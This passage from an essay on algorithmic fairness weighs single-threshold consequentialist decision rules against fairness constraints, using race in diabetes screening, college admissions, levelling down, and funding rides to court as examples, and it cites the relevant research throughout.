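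which is positive when p is above 1/70, or roughly the 1.5% in the guidance. Race does not appear in this expression. It may help a doctor estimate p, but two patients with the same p have the same reason to be screened.

Rules with different thresholds for different groups therefore do worse by this measure. Under equal screening rates, a white patient with a 1.1% risk gets a test and an Asian patient with a 2.4% risk does not. Testing the Asian patient instead would gain 70 × (0.024 − 0.011) = 0.91 units, almost the full cost of a screening. The white patient would not be worse off, because the test was not worth having. Corbett-Davies and colleagues applied the same reasoning to detention in Broward County.

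The argument applies to a goal under which every detected case is equally valuable and every screening equally costly. If early treatment did more good in one group, that group should have a lower threshold. Separate thresholds can also be best for an institution that cares about how it distributes a benefit, such as a college that wants its students to graduate and its class to be diverse.

### How much patients gain

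The race-blind model's errors did little harm on average. Coots and colleagues estimated that adding race was worth 0.015 units per person, or $1.50 if a screening costs $100. Asian patients gained $7.77 on average, white patients $1.60, and Black and Hispanic patients almost nothing. Depending on the group, between 84% and 97% of patients got the same recommendation from both models. The rest had risks near the screening threshold, where being tested makes little difference.

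Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, found the same pattern for three other diseases. They took risk models that doctors already use and averaged over race to make them race-blind. In the table, one unit is the benefit of giving the right treatment or screening to one person who has the disease or would develop it.

| Disease | People whose recommendation stays the same | Benefit of the race-blind model, per 10,000 people | Extra benefit from using race |
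|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular disease | 98% | 388 | 2.0 |
| Breast cancer | 97% | 11 | 0.49 |
| Lung cancer | 95% | 158 | 1.76 |

Using race matters more when treatment is scarce, because the risk threshold for treatment then depends on supply and may be far above the level at which treatment is worthwhile. Suppose only the quarter of adults at highest cardiovascular risk could get statins, which lower cholesterol. The race-blind model would give Black patients 533 units of benefit per 10,000 people, and using race would add about 80. These figures assume that the original models are accurate for every group.

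A consequentialist could use the small gains to defend race-blind medicine. Coots and colleagues say the health benefits of using race may not justify it if, for example, it makes patients trust doctors less. Much of American medicine has moved toward leaving race out. Most laboratories have replaced their race-adjusted estimates of kidney function with a race-free formula, and the American Heart Association has published race-free equations for cardiovascular risk. In Undark's *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), a doctor who dreaded having to guess or ask patients' race for a heart-risk calculator welcomes the new guidelines.

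In *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021), the economist Charles Manski argues that a risk assessment should predict a patient's health as well as possible from whatever a doctor can readily observe, including race, which can improve the prediction even if it does not cause the disease. He knew of no research on how many patients object to the use of race, and suggested that some who do would accept it if the benefit were large enough. In diabetes screening, the patients harmed by leaving race out are mostly Asian, which the average gain from including it does not show.

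### Policies that everyone would reject

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, have a more severe objection to constraints based on causal reasoning, such as counterfactual fairness. They consider a college that can admit only a certain share of its applicants. Everyone with a stake in admissions values each applicant as

chance of graduating + λ × (1 if the applicant is from an under-represented group, 0 if not).

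The more someone values diversity, the higher they set λ, and someone who cares only about graduation sets it at zero. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that for almost every possible population of applicants, policies that satisfy any of several causal conditions are "strongly Pareto dominated". This means the college could have chosen another policy, with more graduates and a more diverse class, that people would prefer whatever their λ.

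The same problem affects ordinary equal error rates, as the scholarship town shows. Suppose the college must select the same share of future graduates from each group, and the same share of applicants who will not graduate. Its best option is then to give about 254 awards to group A and 246 to group B, for 335.4 expected graduates. To meet both conditions, it has to give two or three of group A's awards to applicants with lower grades while rejecting about 49 applicants from the same group with high grades. Giving 252 awards to the best applicants from group A and 248 to the best from group B would raise the expected number of graduates to 335.6 and give group B more awards.

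The college can set one threshold for each group. The number of places and the first condition together determine both thresholds, so the second condition will hold only by coincidence unless the college selects some weaker applicants over stronger ones from the same group. The resulting loss in this example is two awards and a fifth of a graduate, and the theorem does not show that such losses are large.

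Counterfactual fairness can reduce the number of graduates much more. In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, it required the college to admit everyone with the same probability, regardless of test scores. Suppose race affects schooling, and schooling affects students so differently that any applicant might have had any score as a member of the other group. Her chance of admission must then equal the average chance across all the scores she might have had in that group. If she has the highest chance of any applicant, everyone in the other group must have the same chance, because an average can equal the highest value only if every value in it is the same. Applying the same reasoning to a member of the other group shows that everyone in her own group must have that chance too. In the scholarship town, such a lottery would produce 275 graduates, 60 fewer than equal awards would.

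The results depend on several assumptions:

- People agree on which applicants are worth admitting at all and on how to rank applicants within each group. They disagree only about how much diversity matters.
- Applicants' values are spread smoothly. In the scholarship town they take only a few values, so the town illustrates the theorem but is not strictly covered by it.
- "Almost every" population leaves out those in which the conditions happen to fit together.
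- For the lottery result, the effect of race on scores must vary from student to student.

The last assumption fails in the earlier example, where better-funded schools added exactly ten marks to each of their students' scores and the college could correct for the difference. Nilforoshan and colleagues think such uniform effects are rare in practice, which seems right.

One causal condition can be an exception to the main theorem. It requires that the same share of each group's rejected applicants would have graduated if the college had admitted them. Even this condition leads to a dominated policy in some common situations where the under-represented group has a lower graduation rate.

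The theorem does not cover DeDeo's condition of equal selection rates. When the scholarship college gives each group 250 awards, it cannot gain graduates without taking awards from group B, so someone who values group B's share highly enough has no reason to object. The theorem also leaves out people who care about how the college decides. An applicant who thinks her race should not affect her chances through her schooling might accept a smaller and less diverse group of graduates, and no value of λ represents her view.

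### Levelling down

"Levelling down" is philosophers' term for achieving equality by making better-off people worse off without benefiting anyone else. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) argues that standard methods for making algorithms fair often do this.

A hypothetical system predicts lung cancer but misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Its developers can lower the threshold for Black patients, which catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms. Eventually, lowering it further would cause too many false alarms to be justified. If a gap remains, the developers can close it only by missing more cancers among white patients, which helps no Black patient.

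Software that equalises two rates with the smallest loss of accuracy will usually raise one and lower the other. It changes the decisions based on the least certain predictions, because changing these reduces accuracy the least, and both groups contain such cases. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran two popular fairness toolkits on standard example data and found that both closed gaps partly by lowering the better-off group's rate. Developers can easily overlook this because they often report only the size of the gap.

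Lowering one group's rate is not always levelling down, because another group may gain. When the scholarship college switches to equal awards, 50 scholarships move from group A to group B. The college would be levelling down if it gave each group 200 scholarships and left the other 100 unawarded. A college that wants graduates would not do this, because only 280 students would graduate, but the requirement of equal selection rates allows it.

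Public bodies have sometimes chosen such options. When Jackson, Mississippi, had to desegregate its swimming pools, it closed them instead, and the US Supreme Court upheld the closure in *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971). Black residents gained no access to a pool, and the city showed that it preferred having no public pools to integrated ones. But public bodies can also level down to press for change. Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while courts considered whether the state could exclude same-sex couples, and many gay and lesbian residents saw this as support.

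Someone who values only equality has no objection to levelling down. Most egalitarians also care about how well off people are, so they can oppose it and still think inequality is bad. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing the requirement that rates be equal with a minimum for every group:

rate for group g ≥ m, for every g.

An institution cannot meet a minimum rate by lowering anyone's rate. On census data about income, a standard equality constraint raised the rate of favourable predictions for women and lowered it for men. A minimum set at the men's original rate raised the women's rate to match and left the men's unchanged, although the model lost more accuracy overall. The scholarship college could likewise promise at least 250 awards to each group. With 500 scholarships, it would make the same awards as under strict equality, but it could no longer meet its commitment by leaving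 money unspent.

A minimum rate can hurt people when the decision does not always benefit them. Weerts and colleagues describe a preventive treatment with severe side effects, which harms patients who would never have developed the disease. The bank in Liu and colleagues' example can similarly harm people if it has to lend to those who are likely to default. In such cases it would be safer to require the institution to help a minimum share of the people in need, and to limit the harm to everyone else.

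### Stating what each outcome is worth

A consequentialist can avoid fixed rates. In *Learning to Be Fair*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2021) propose that the people with a stake in a decision first state how much they value its possible outcomes. An algorithm then searches for the policy with the highest total value.

Their example is a public defender's office in Santa Clara County, California, that wants to pay for clients' rides to court. Clients who miss a hearing may face arrest and weeks in jail. If the office wants as many people as possible to attend, it should offer rides where each dollar raises attendance most, which favours people who live near the courthouse. The county's Vietnamese residents tend to live farther away. Using records of 22,283 cases, the researchers estimated that with a budget of about $80,000, the office would spend $7.40 per white client and $5.38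 per Vietnamese client. Under their proposal, it would instead maximise

expected value of rides and attendance − Σ λ_g × |spending per person in group g − average spending per person|.

The weight λ_g states how much the office would sacrifice to reduce the difference for group g.

Weights that people agree on are hard to find. In *Designing equitable algorithms*, 144 Americans considered a hypothetical city where Black residents live farther from the courthouse. A fixed budget for rides could get 730 more people to court if about 30% of the rides went to Black residents, or 710 if half did. An equal split was the most popular choice, and only 19% chose to maximise attendance. Many others wanted Black residents to receive more than half of the rides.

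*EARN Fairness* (2024) asked 18 people with no background in AI to choose a fairness measure for credit ratings. They had good reasons for different choices, no measure was a clear favourite, and groups usually compromised by combining several measures. *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (2019) avoids numerical weights by asking people questions about pairs of individuals, such as whether two applicants must get the same result. But someone still has to choose whom to ask. *Formalising trade-offs beyond algorithmic fairness* (2021) would have each decision-maker select "Key Ethics Indicators" that reflect its own values, which makes those values visible but leaves the choice with the institution.

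This alternative also starts with an ethical commitment, because the office must choose λ_g before the algorithm can optimise anything, and records of past hearings cannot determine that choice. The diabetes example also depends on a commitment, since its calculation gives a detected case equal value in every group and leaves out any harm from treating race as medically important. Consequentialists can therefore agree with DeDeo that choosing variables does not settle what is fair and that people must state their values before fitting a policy to the data.

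Weights and constraints differ on whether anything can outweigh values such as equal spending. If fares rose so much that equal spending kept far more people from getting to court, an office using weights might stop spending equally, but an office under a constraint would not.

### Unreliable estimates and individual complaints

Defenders of constraints can accept the mathematics and still distrust the estimates that go into it. Card and Smith discuss rule consequentialism, the view that people should follow whichever rules have the best results overall, even when breaking one seems better in a particular case. One argument for it is that people often misjudge particular cases. They may also benefit from misjudging them. A lender that could trade equality against profit would choose the weight on equality and forecast the lost profit itself, so it would gain by exaggerating the loss.

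Estimates made in good faith can also be wrong. Chohlas-Wood, Coots, Goel and Nyarko trained a diabetes model on doctors' diagnoses, leaving out the survey's blood tests, and the model underestimated everyone's risk. The errors were worst for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, probably because they had less access to doctors. Including race in the model did not correct the errors. A minimum screening rate for each group might have reduced the harm.

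This defence supports only constraints that work. If good evidence shows that race-blind screening harms Asian patients and brings no compensating benefit, a rule consequentialist should change the rule. Someone who believes that judging people by race is wrong in itself does not have to change it, but should admit that keeping it harms those patients.

Another reply is that a policy can wrong someone even if it increases total well-being. Card and Smith point out that the total hides how well-being is distributed. Consider 1,000 white patients who each have a 1.3% risk of diabetes. Screening them all would cost 1,000 units and find 13 cases, worth 910, so the single-threshold rule leaves them unscreened. The 13 lose the chance of early treatment, but their complaint is weak, because nobody could tell who they were and, on the available evidence, the expected cost of screening exceeded the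 expected benefit for each of them.

Unlike a screened patient, a defendant detained to prevent crime bears the burden of a decision that benefits other people. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon held that an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any principles that nobody could reasonably reject. A patient has little reason to reject a screening rule that gives her the best prospects, but a defendant who would not have reoffended may have good reason to reject a detention rule, even if it reduces total harm.

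### Which cases favour each side

Diabetes screening is a strong case for the consequentialists. There are enough tests for everyone who would benefit, doctors and patients want the same thing, and blood tests provide a good check on the predictions. Requiring equal screening rates would harm people in both groups for no clear purpose. A ban on using race is easier to defend than equal rates, because the health benefits of using race are small and some patients may value race-blind treatment more than those benefits.

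When treatments are scarce, a general rule about using race in medical predictions is harder to justify. If statins were rationed, a race-aware model would direct more of them to Black patients. But hospitals abandoned race-adjusted kidney estimates partly because those estimates might push Black patients down the transplant list. A hospital that wants to protect Black patients therefore has to examine each use of race separately.

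The case for constraints is stronger in lending and pretrial detention. A lender can profit from a mistaken estimate, arrest records may reflect biased policing, and the people harmed by a decision are often not the ones who benefit. But these problems do not show that equal selection rates are the right constraint. The Broward estimates suggest that equal detention rates could lead to more violent crime, and the victims would also have grounds for complaint. Limiting how long anyone can be detained based on a prediction might protect defendants better.

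The rides to court are harder to classify. In the invented city, splitting the rides equally means that 20 more people miss their hearings and risk arrest. Maximising attendance gives most rides to white residents because they live closer to the courthouse. Whichever policy the office chooses, it cannot tell the people who lose out that the policy was the best bet for them.
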